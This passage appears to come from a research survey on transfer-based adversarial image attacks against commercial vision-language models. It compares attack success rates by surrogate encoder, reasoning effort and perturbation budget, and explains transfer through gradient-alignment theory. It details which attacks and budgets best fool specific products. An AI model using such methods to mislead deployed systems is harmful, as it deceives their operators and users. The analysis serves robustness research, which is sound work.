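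Zhao and colleagues followed this up with pairs of surrogates that shared a patch size. These are the success rates:

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

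The last two rows are nearly a controlled comparison, since they differ mainly in patch size. Each pairs an OpenAI encoder with one trained on LAION. Changing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels raised the success rate on Claude 3.7 from 16% to 70%, but lowered it on the other two victims. Claude 3.7 was therefore not robust in general. Most attacks of the time used surrogates whose perturbations transferred poorly to it, and a researcher who tried only those would have concluded that it was nearly immune.

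The reason patch size mattered so much is less certain. Li and colleagues suggest that encoders with large patches preserve the overall structure of the target, and that Claude responds to consistent overall content while GPT-4o and Gemini respond to detail. They inferred this explanation from their results and did not test it separately. Claude's encoder might simply have resembled the CLIP models with 32-pixel patches, but only Anthropic could check that directly.

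A better choice of patch size doesn't explain the later rise in attack success rates on Claude. Only one of the five surrogates in the second group's test had 32-pixel patches, compared with one of three in the original M-Attack, yet M-Attack did far better on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 than it had on Claude 3.5. The newer Claude models must process images more like the common surrogates do. A new vision encoder would explain this, but so might a change in how the system resizes images, and there isn't enough evidence in these studies to distinguish the two.

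For the GPT-6 models, the evidence about surrogates is weaker. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with three different sets, keeping all other settings fixed:

| Surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four CLIP encoders | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| The same four, plus InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 73% | 75% | 83% |
| Three of the four, plus InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 74% | 62% | 81% |

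The two additional models seem to help, which suggests that an ensemble of only CLIP encoders lacks something the GPT-6 models rely on. But the second and third sets differ by only one CLIP encoder, and their rates on GPT-6.1 Sol are 13 points apart. It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from the encoder and how much from the variation between runs described in the previous section. In two of the other runs described there, the four CLIP encoders alone came within 6 points of the larger sets on GPT-6 Astra.

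The experiment with matched pairs would be more informative, but Zhao and colleagues report it only for the older victim models. If one pair worked far better than the others on GPT-6 Astra, that model's resistance would look like Claude 3.7's. If all the pairs did badly, OpenAI might have made its models more robust, for instance by training them on perturbed images, though this is currently a guess.

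Measurements on open models give another reason to expect a mismatch. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared which parts of an image matter most to different models. They took the most important 20% of patches for each of two models and divided the number of patches in both selections by the number in either. SigLIP, another family of encoders, had an overlap of 0.16 with one CLIP encoder and 0.10 with another. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.11, since they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%. By this measure, SigLIP and the CLIP encoders agreed little more than expected by chance.

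The overlap between LLaVA and the CLIP encoders was also 0.11, even though LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder. The patches that matter most to an encoder by itself thus often differ from those the full model uses to write an answer. An attack can lose its effect if the changed regions have little influence on either the victim's encoder or its language model. The overlap with LLaVA was higher, at 0.22, when Zhang and colleagues selected the patches most relevant to a written description of the image.

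Their measurements make poor transfer plausible, but they cannot explain the difference between GPT-6 and Claude, because nobody outside the two companies can map which patches are important to these closed models. It is also unclear why perturbations from CLIP encoders succeed on nearly every image with some commercial systems despite this apparent disagreement. Maps of important patches may be a poor measure of how similarly two models represent the image as a whole.

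### Longer reasoning

In the first tests, models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering were fooled about as often as models that don't, though reasoning might be expected to help them spot a manipulated image. Li and colleagues made the comparison in 2025. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 95% with GPT-4o. It succeeded on 35% with Claude 3.7 using extended thinking and 37% without it, and on 81% with the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 and 78% with the ordinary one. All these differences could easily be due to chance.

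Zhao and colleagues could run a cleaner test on GPT-5 because it can run at different levels of reasoning effort. They tried three levels and four attacks. Each cell gives the success rate and then the keyword rate at the loosest threshold.

| Attack | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 8%, 8% | 6%, 9% | 7%, 10% |
| M-Attack | 98%, 89% | 96%, 85% | 93%, 80% |
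| FOA-Attack | 94%, 90% | 96%, 90% | 96%, 87% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100%, 92% | 96%, 90% | 99%, 88% |

The success rates show no consistent pattern across levels of reasoning effort. The keyword rates for the three effective attacks are all lowest at high effort, with M-Attack's falling by 9 points and the others' by 3 or 4. Longer reasoning may protect the model slightly, or its output may just include fewer of the target's details. At least nine in ten attacks still succeeded by the similarity score.

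Li and colleagues guess that reasoning in text leaves the vision component unchanged, which fits the GPT-5 results. The o3 model is a harder test of this guess because it can zoom in on part of an image and look again, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98% of images with o3. In some responses, o3 described the centre of the picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final answer remained close to the target. A closer look evidently doesn't help much if the enlarged region still contains the perturbation and passes through the same encoder.

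Zhao and colleagues ran all three GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort, so it is unknown whether more reasoning would help them. GPT-5 was so easy to fool that its descriptions contained little doubt for reasoning to act on. M-Attack-V2 fails against GPT-6 Astra on almost half of the larger sample, so more of the images may be borderline, and more reasoning could have a larger effect in either direction.

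## How does success change with the perturbation budget?

Nearly all the success rates in the previous section were measured at ε = 16. The rates are usually much lower at smaller budgets, but the size of the drop depends on the attack and the victim model.

Kurakin and colleagues studied how the perturbation budget affects transfer between image classifiers in 2016. They used a surrogate to perturb 1,000 random images and kept only those that it classified correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it. They called the share of these images that the victim also misclassified the transfer rate. Suppose the surrogate classifies 780 of the 1,000 clean images correctly, the attack fools it on 750 of those, and the victim misclassifies 300 of the 750. The transfer rate is then 300/750, or 40%. The ASR reported for commercial VLMs is instead a share of all images, including any on which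 the attack failed even against the surrogate.

The transfer rate rose with ε for every method in this test. The surrogate and the victim were both Inception v3 classifiers, trained from different random starting weights. When ε doubled from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled both models grew by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%. These are relative increases, so a transfer rate of 40% at ε = 8 would have risen to more than 47% at ε = 16.

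The surrogate itself could be fooled with a far smaller budget. Kurakin and colleagues ran an iterative attack that pushed each image towards the label the classifier rated least likely. It cut the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 from 78% to 23% at ε = 2, 6% at ε = 4 and 2% at ε = 8. An attacker who chose the budget by testing only on the surrogate would therefore set it too low.

The iterated attacks in these experiments also took more steps at larger budgets (10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16), so the extra steps may account for part of the rise in their transfer rates. FGSM's transfer rate rose too, though it takes a single step at any budget.

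### Three budgets on commercial models

Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each tested several attacks on commercial models at ε = 4, 8 and 16, with 100 image pairs and the similarity threshold of 0.3. Each cell below gives the success rates at the three budgets, from smallest to largest. These are the 2025 results from Li and colleagues:

| Victim | AttackVLM | SSA-CWA | AnyAttack | M-Attack |
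|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 → 1 → 2% | 3 → 4 → 9% | 5 → 13 → 42% | 26 → 82 → 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0 → 2 → 0% | 4 → 6 → 4% | 5 → 14 → 48% | 11 → 46 → 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0 → 0 → 0% | 1 → 1 → 5% | 2 → 6 → 23% | 1 → 5 → 29% |

Zhao and colleagues added M-Attack-V2 and used newer victims:

| Victim | AttackVLM | SSA-CWA | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 → 1 → 2% | 4 → 2 → 11% | 0 → 3 → 28% | 4 → 23 → 40% | 13 → 44 → 68% |
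| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 → 2 → 3% | 2 → 7 → 12% | 0 → 5 → 19% | 8 → 18 → 40% | 20 → 51 → 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 → 2 → 2% | 5 → 5 → 13% | 2 → 7 → 22% | 6 → 12 → 24% | 19 → 49 → 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 → 1 → 1% | 1 → 2 → 10% | 1 → 9 → 34% | 9 → 47 → 88% | 20 → 69 → 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 → 0 → 1% | 1 → 7 → 26% | 1 → 9 → 49% | 24 → 75 → 95% | 57 → 98 → 100% |

As the budget grew, AttackVLM's success rate stayed between 0% and 3% on all eight victims, about what chance would produce. Its perturbations did grow. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, its average change per pixel value rose from about 2.8 levels at ε = 4 to 5.4 at ε = 8 and 9.4 at ε = 16. M-Attack's average change at ε = 16 was smaller, at 7.9 levels, yet it succeeded on 95% of pairs with Grok 4.7, compared with 1% for AttackVLM. SSA-CWA changed values by about 15.3 levels on average, close to the maximum of 16, but succeeded on only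 26% of pairs with the same model.

A larger budget helps only if the attack changes the image in ways that other models also respond to. An attack that fails at ε = 4 may still do this. AnyAttack looked as ineffective as AttackVLM at that budget, with success rates of 0% to 5%, but at ε = 16 it reached 42% on GPT-4o and 49% on Grok 4.7.

### How much budget each victim requires

The budget an attack needs also differs widely between victim models. The next table gives the smallest of the three budgets at which each attack succeeded on at least half of the pairs.

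| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 | 16 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 | none | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | none | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | none | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | none | 16 |

Some of these entries are based on very small differences. For example, at ε = 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 51% of pairs with GPT-6.1 Sol and 49% with GPT-6 Luna, so the two models are effectively tied. But the difference between Grok 4.7 and the OpenAI models is much too large to be due to chance.

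An attack's success rate against a victim model at one budget poorly predicts its rate at another. At ε = 16, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on nearly every pair against both Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but at ε = 4 its rate was 57% against Grok 4.7 and 20% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its rate against GPT-6.1 Sol was also 20% at ε = 4, but at ε = 16 it reached only 64%, compared with 94% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

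Zhao and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 5.5 out of their budget test. At ε = 16, M-Attack-V2 fools it about as often as it fools Grok and Gemini, but the success rate at ε = 4 could be close to Grok's, close to Gemini's or different from both. The results for Claude 3.5 can't replace the missing test, because M-Attack has become far more effective against Claude since then.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five more commercial models, keeping the budget at 16 but using a larger sample of 1,000 pairs per model and the stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. Success again varied widely between models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 25% of pairs against GPT-5.6 Luna, 30% against GPT-5.6 Terra, 32% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 55% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 67% against Claude Opus 5. The success rate of their own attack, IAU-FOA, varied less, from 56% against GPT-5.6 Luna to 81% against Gemini 3.7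 Flash.

Training may be one reason for such differences, and researchers can measure its effect on open classifiers. In *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021) computed perturbations on Inception v3 at ε = 16 and tested them on two versions of Inception-ResNet v2, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training set. A standard iterated attack with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, fooled the ordinary version on 51% of images and the adversarially trained one on 6%. Their own method, which selects image transformations such as scaling and rotation to suit each picture, raised those rates to 94% and 43%.

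Although these attacks were untargeted, the results show that training alone can make a budget of 16 far less effective against the same architecture, and that a better attack can recover much of the lost effectiveness.

### The exception at ε = 4

M-Attack-V2's 57% success rate on Grok 4.7 is the main exception to the rule that small budgets fail. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 47% to 66%, well above the 20% that the attack reached on the next most vulnerable models at the same small budget.

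The keyword measure supports the result. With M-Attack-V2 at ε = 4, Grok's descriptions contained at least one of the target's keywords for 68% of pairs, more than half of the keywords for 52% and all of them for 15%. For AttackVLM at the same budget, the figures were 13%, 6% and 0%, so accidental matches explain only a small part of M-Attack-V2's rates. The older M-Attack also did better on Grok at ε = 4 than on any other model in that test, with a success rate of 24%.

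At ε = 16, Grok's descriptions contained every keyword for 50% of pairs, more than three times the share at ε = 4. Perturbations at ε = 4 often changed the subject Grok described, but they conveyed fewer of the target's details.

It is unknown why Grok is so susceptible. The result comes from a single test by the attack's developers, so the test is worth repeating with more pairs.

Elsewhere, "fail" means the attack works on a minority of images. M-Attack reached 26% on GPT-4o at ε = 4, and M-Attack-V2 reached 13% to 20% on the three GPT-6 models. The GPT-6 results are clearly above AttackVLM's 0% to 2%, though Zhao and colleagues call them weak. M-Attack's 4% on GPT-6 Astra and 1% on Claude 3.5 can't be distinguished from chance.

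The rule no longer holds for several victim models by ε = 8. M-Attack succeeded on 82% of pairs against GPT-4o, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 69% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% against Grok 4.7.

### A better attack can replace some of the budget

M-Attack-V2 at ε = 8 did about as well as M-Attack at ε = 16, or better, on four of the five newer victims:

| Victim | M-Attack-V2, ε = 4 | M-Attack, ε = 8 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 8 | M-Attack, ε = 16 |
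|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 23% | 44% | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 18% | 51% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 12% | 49% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 47% | 69% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 75% | 98% | 95% |

M-Attack-V2 did about as well as M-Attack with twice the perturbation budget on the OpenAI models and Grok, but not on Gemini. Its advantage was smaller at the low end of the budget range. At ε = 4, it was clearly behind M-Attack at ε = 8 on Gemini and Grok, and the differences on the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

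Estimates of the budget an attacker needs therefore depend on the attacks available at the time. In 2025, M-Attack's published results suggested that ε = 4 was too small for any of the commercial models tested. A year later, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on more than half of the pairs with one model at that budget. The victim models had also changed, but on that same model, Grok 4.7, M-Attack-V2 more than doubled M-Attack's success rate.

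### How firm the curves are

The rise in success from ε = 4 to ε = 8 is better established than the rest of the pattern. M-Attack-V2 gained 30 or 31 points on each of the three OpenAI models, more than the 18-point difference between its runs on GPT-6 Luna at ε = 16.

The rise from ε = 8 to ε = 16 is less certain. For the older attacks, Zhao and colleagues report the same rates at ε = 16 in the budget test as in their main comparison, but the rates for M-Attack-V2 differ. On GPT-6 Luna, doubling the budget raised M-Attack-V2's success rate by 9 points in the budget test, but the gain would be 27 points using the ε = 16 rate from the main comparison. The share of Luna's descriptions with at least one matching keyword in the budget test fell from 61% at ε = 8 to 53% at ε = 16, although a larger budget gives the attack more freedom, so the run at ε = 16 probably came out low. On GPT-6 Astra,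 the gain was 24 points in the budget test but would be only 16 using the rate from the main comparison.

On the easier victim models, the success rate gets so close to 100% that it can hide further gains. The strictest keyword measure, the share of descriptions containing every keyword, has more room to rise. For M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from 5% at ε = 4 to 28% at ε = 8 and 47% at ε = 16, so the last doubling still added a good deal of detail. For M-Attack on GPT-4o, it was 3%, 12% and 13% at the same budgets, so almost all of the gain came from the first doubling.

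Neither test used a budget below ε = 4 or above ε = 16, so they can't show how small a perturbation would still fool Grok, or whether M-Attack-V2 would succeed on nearly every image against the GPT-6 models with a larger budget. The attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra was still rising at ε = 16, which suggests that a larger budget would raise it further, though the perturbation would also be more visible.

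Jia and colleagues ran AdvDiffVLM without the ε = 16 cap, and it still did worse than M-Attack did under the cap. It succeeded on 6% of pairs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 12% with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Claude Opus 4.8. But AdvDiffVLM works too differently from M-Attack-V2 for these results to predict how M-Attack-V2 would do at ε = 32.

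## Why do small budgets fail to transfer?

Tests by Kurakin and colleagues showed that a small budget is usually enough to fool the surrogate, but most attacks on commercial models fail at ε = 4. The standard explanation is that the surrogate and the victim are sensitive to different details. The attack moves each pixel value in the direction that affects the surrogate. On the victim, most of these effects cancel out, and a larger budget magnifies whatever remains.

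### How alignment sets the budget

The argument is easiest to follow for a victim that picks one answer from a list. Let m be its margin on the clean image, the amount by which the score of its current answer exceeds the score of the runner-up. The answer changes once the margin falls to zero. Let g be the gradient of the margin, with one entry gⱼ for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

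new margin ≈ m + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ = m + ⟨g, δ⟩

This is a first-order approximation because it treats g as constant while the image changes.

A white-box attacker moves every value by the full ε against the sign of its gradient entry, as in FGSM. The margin then falls by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + … + |gₙ|. To first order, no other perturbation within the budget does better, so the smallest budget that changes the answer is

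ε(white-box) = m / ‖g‖₁

A transfer attacker doesn't know g and uses the surrogate's gradient instead. Let s be the list of its signs, each +1 or −1. The perturbation is −εs, and it lowers the victim's margin by ε⟨g, s⟩. Dividing this by the white-box fall gives the gradient alignment:

a = ⟨g, s⟩ / ‖g‖₁

The victim's margin therefore falls by about ε·a·‖g‖₁. Setting this equal to m gives the budget that the transfer attack needs, provided a is positive:

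ε(transfer) = m / (a‖g‖₁) = ε(white-box) / a

With three pixel values, g might be (4, −2, 1) and s might be (+1, +1, +1). The signs agree on the first and third values and disagree on the second, so the alignment is (4 + 1 − 2)/7 = 3/7, or about 0.43. In general, a is the share of the victim's total gradient on which the signs agree, minus the share on which they disagree. An alignment of 0.05 means the signs agree on 52.5% of the gradient and disagree on 47.5%. If a is negative, the perturbation strengthens the victim's original answer.

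In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked this out in detail for an ℓ2 budget, where the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They noted that similar results hold for ℓ∞.

Suppose a victim's white-box budget is 0.5 and the surrogate's alignment with the victim is 0.05. The transfer attack then needs a budget of ε = 0.5/0.05 = 10.

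| Budget ε | Share of the victim's margin removed | Victim's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | unchanged |
| 8 | 80% | unchanged |
| 10 | 100% | on the point of changing |
| 16 | 160% | changed |

At ε = 8, the attack has done four-fifths of the work, but a success rate would record it as a plain failure.

### Better than chance, but only just

An alignment of 0.05 is far above what random signs achieve. With random signs, each term gⱼsⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the terms mostly cancel and their sum has a typical size of ‖g‖₂, the ordinary length of the gradient. The typical size of a is therefore ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁. If all n entries of the gradient are equally large, this is 1/√n, or 0.0026 for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. If the entries follow a bell curve around zero, it is about 25% higher, at 0.0032.

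Random signs give an alignment of about 0.003 in magnitude, and it is negative half the time. In the example above, fooling a victim with a white-box budget of 0.5 would require ε ≈ 167, about two-thirds of the full pixel range. An alignment of 0.05 is more than 15 times the chance level.

Measurements on image classifiers show weak alignment too. In the 2016 work that misled Clarifai, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were almost at right angles. They concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of transfer, that perturbations closely match the weights of different models, does not hold at ImageNet's scale. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, measured an average cosine of 0.185 among their surrogates and 0.024 between the surrogates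 and models outside the ensemble.

A cosine of 0.024 is an angle of nearly 89 degrees, so "almost at right angles" is a fair description. The cosine is still about nine times what two random directions would give on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the entries of both gradients are normally distributed, a equals the cosine on average, and a white-box budget of 0.5 becomes a transfer budget of about 21. Perturbations can therefore transfer between models with nearly perpendicular gradients at budgets like those in the published attacks, but not at small ones.

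### Why success rises gradually

For a single image, the formula gives a sharp threshold. But images differ in how confident the victim is, how steep its gradient is and how well the surrogate happens to match it. Here are five invented images:

| Image | White-box budget | Alignment a | Budget needed for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
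| D | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 |

The attack succeeds on one in five images at ε = 4, two in five at ε = 8 and four in five at ε = 16. Each image has a threshold, the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on it, and the success rate at any budget is the share of images with thresholds at or below that budget. Because the thresholds are spread over a range of budgets, the success rate rises smoothly as the budget grows.

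Liu and colleagues measured how large a perturbation must be to transfer between classifiers. They computed one perturbation per image on VGG-16, scaled it up in small steps, and recorded the smallest size that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. This size varied widely between images. With the signed version of the perturbation, fooling both models on every image required root-mean-square changes of up to about 87 levels.

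The budget tests on commercial models are consistent with this pattern. M-Attack-V2 had success rates of 13%, 44% and 68% on GPT-6 Astra at budgets of 4, 8 and 16. These rates would mean that 13% of the pairs had a threshold of 4 or less, 31% between 4 and 8, 24% between 8 and 16, and 32% above 16. This breakdown is only approximate, because the attack computes a new perturbation for each budget instead of scaling up the old one.

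### What alignment depends on

Demontis and colleagues tested whether alignment predicts transfer on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the victims on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others, using several kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks. Across surrogate-victim pairs, alignment was significantly correlated with the ratio of the victim's error rate under the transfer attack to its error rate under a white-box attack. The main findings also held for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps.

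They also trained a simple and a complex version of each kind of classifier, using a training penalty to control how irregular the learned function could be. The simple versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool, as the formula predicts, because a smaller ‖g‖₁ raises the white-box budget and therefore the transfer budget. The simple versions were also better surrogates on average, because their gradients were more stable and closer to those of other models. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did almost as well, so an attacker may not need much data to find useful directions, at least for a task this easy.

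A correlation does not show that alignment causes transfer, since models with similar gradients may be similar in other ways too. Training experiments test this more directly. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), the median transfer rate was about 92% for small digit classifiers trained to have parallel gradients and about 17% for those trained to have perpendicular ones. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) reports that transfer between two networks drops significantly when training reduces the cosine between their gradients. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) keeps the architectures similar, so differences in design cannot explain the result, and also finds less transfer between models whose gradients are less alike.

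These experiments are good evidence that alignment matters for classifiers. But in the simplest form of the account, perpendicular gradients should give almost no transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the 17%. Either the training did not make the gradients fully perpendicular, or some perturbations succeed for reasons that the gradient at the clean image doesn't capture.

### How many directions two models share

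Many different perturbation directions can usually fool a model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that if a direction only needs a cosine of at least c with the gradient to fool the model, up to 1/c² mutually perpendicular directions will work, as long as the image has that many values. For c = 0.05, that is 400 directions. This abundance of weakly aligned directions helps explain why some directions can fool two models with very different gradients.

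Researchers counted the perpendicular perturbations that fooled both the surrogate and the victim when both were simple neural networks that read handwritten digits. On average, about 44 perturbations per image fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the shared perturbations fooled the victim 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are more common in image recognition, an average of only about 15 perturbations fooled the surrogate, and only about 2 of these also fooled the victim.

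The same group measured how far each image was from the point where a model changes its answer. Along the surrogate's adversarial direction, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.64, and the corresponding points for the surrogate and victim were 0.32 apart, so a perturbation about 20% larger than the surrogate required would typically fool both. When the victim was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still small compared with the perturbations of size 5 in these tests.

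If commercial VLMs behaved like these digit classifiers, perturbations would transfer at budgets only slightly above the white-box budget. The failures at ε = 4 and the ImageNet gradients suggest a much larger gap. The digit images have only 784 pixel values and the task is simple, so results on them are a poor guide to the size of the gap for photographs, even if the mechanism is the same.

### A shared perturbation can exist and still be out of reach

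Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that accurate classifiers share some small perturbations. The theorem assumes that a smooth function produces every image from a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. "Smooth" here means that changing the list by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance. Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share q of images, and that no class is too common (its share plus q must not exceed one half). Then, for a random image,

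probability that some v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ η changes both answers ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)) − 2q

For η = 2L and q = 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.73, so at least 73% of images have a perturbation of size 2L or less that changes both classifiers' answers. After suitable scaling, a typical image has a norm of at least √(d − 1), so the shared perturbation is small relative to the image when L is far below √d.

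The assumptions limit what this shows about photographs. The proof covers any classifier, including human vision, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, no smooth function with a large d can describe natural images. In that case, the proof's premise is false for photographs. The theorem also uses the ℓ2 norm, so v might exceed an ℓ∞ budget. It covers only untargeted errors and does not guarantee that the two classifiers make the same mistake.

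Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show an attacker how to find v. In the invented example, suppose the surrogate, like the victim, has a white-box budget of 0.5. Someone who could see both gradients could use the surrogate's signs on a random half of the pixel values and the victim's signs on the other half. Each model would respond fully to its own half and hardly at all to the other, so the alignment would be about 0.5 for both, and a budget of about 1 would fool both. An attacker who can see only the surrogate's gradient can't compute this perturbation and needs a budget of 10.

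Tramèr and colleagues built a case where transfer fails completely. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them. They then added a mark to two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs on 3s and the same sign on 7s. A linear classifier only adds up weighted pixel values, so it cannot use this mark, but a quadratic one can multiply the two pixels and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

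After training on the marked images, both classifiers were still easy to fool. The usual gradient attack fooled the linear one, and changing the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation fooled the other model, and fooling both required combining the perturbations. The example is artificial, and Tramèr's group left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. But it disproves the general claim that attacks must transfer between any two accurate models that are easy to fool. A closed model could therefore resist transfer from every available surrogate and still be easy to fool for anyone who has its weights.

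### Where the first-order account breaks down

The derivation treats the victim's gradient as constant, but in a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes. Liu and colleagues saw a sign of this when they scaled up their perturbations. The sizes that fooled both models sometimes formed several separate intervals, so an image could succeed at one size, fail at a larger one and succeed again at a still larger one. This would not happen if the margin fell in a straight line, because it would cross zero only once.

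Curvature may also help explain why transfer often works better in one direction than in the other. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used an iterated attack at ε = 15. Perturbations made on the classifier DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, but those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. The cosine between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain the difference.

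*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* accounts for this kind of asymmetry by also considering the size of each model's gradient. In the formula, a victim with a small gradient needs a larger budget. Gradient size is unlikely to fully explain the asymmetry here, because perturbations from a third model, ResNet-101, fooled the two victims at similar rates (46.9% for DenseNet-121 and 41.6% for VGG-13). Wu and colleagues also found that perturbations transfer less well when the surrogate's loss varies erratically from point to point. The gradient of such a surrogate at one point is a poor guide to the surrounding region, let alone to another model.

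Smoother surrogates do not always improve transfer, however. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that training surrogates on images with small perturbations improved transfer, but training them on images with large perturbations reduced it. They argue that this training helps transfer by smoothing the surrogate's loss, but hurts it by making the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary models. This partly contradicts the advice from Demontis's group to use strongly simplified surrogates.

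Zhang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability of transfer that accounts for both factors. It subtracts a penalty proportional to √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients on any image. The square root is zero when S = 1 but about 1.4 when S = 0.02. The bound therefore guarantees little for pairs as weakly aligned as those Chen and colleagues measured, even though perturbations do transfer between such models.

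A targeted attack needs an even larger budget because it has to raise one chosen answer above all the others, usually from a much lower score, while an untargeted attack only has to push the current answer below the runner-up. The margin m is therefore larger, and a has to be computed for the gradient that leads to the chosen answer. Liu and colleagues found that many untargeted perturbations computed on a single classifier transferred, but targeted ones almost never transferred with the chosen label.

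For attacks on VLMs, m can stand for how much the image's similarity to the target image must increase in the victim's encoder before the model's description changes. The algebra is the same, but no one outside the company can compute this m because it depends on its language model.

### What happens to the image on the way in

A closed service may also round, resize or compress an image before the encoder processes it. Rounding matters only for the smallest budgets. Pixel values in an image file are whole numbers, so the file cannot store a change of 0.5, and the white-box attack in the invented example would have to change some values by 1 and leave the others alone. At ε = 4 and above, rounding shifts each value by at most half a level, and these errors have almost no effect on the victim model because they are close to random.

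Resizing can weaken a perturbation much more. Suppose the service halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. If the perturbation's signs vary randomly from pixel to pixel, the average of four changes of ±ε has a typical size of ε/2, so a budget of 8 has roughly the effect of 4. If neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, the perturbation keeps its full strength. Averaging is linear, so the first-order formula still holds if g describes the victim and its resizing step together. An attacker who doesn't know how the service resizes images will have a lower a.

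JPEG compression fits the formula less well. It represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. A perturbation that changes a strength by much less than half a step often disappears, while a larger one may push it to the next multiple. This could make small budgets fail more often than the formula predicts. However, some strengths in the clean image are already close to a rounding boundary, where a small change can shift them by a full step.

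### What has been measured on vision-language models

Nearly all the direct evidence about gradients comes from classifiers, including the training experiments, the counts of shared directions and the distances between decision boundaries. Many of those tests used small images of digits.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that match images with captions, which are close relatives of VLMs that write answers. It computed perturbations on a surrogate CLIP model from three starting points: a real photograph, random noise, and the average of all images in the dataset. Each perturbation was then added to the real photograph and tested on the surrogate and three other models. All three kinds worked on the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, which have a different design, perturbations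 from noise or the average image lost more of their effect than those from the photograph, and the gradients were also less aligned. These two kinds transferred better to a second CLIP model with a different type of vision encoder, where alignment was also higher.

The first-order account predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from only three victim models and an untargeted attack. Yu and colleagues then removed the part of the surrogate's gradient that appears even without a meaningful image, and tested the resulting attack on commercial models. On GPT-4o, their attack disrupted the match between image and text more than a rival method did for 576 images, and less for 347. According to their first-order analysis, the correction helps only if the removed direction works against the attack on the victim, which they could not check on a closed model.

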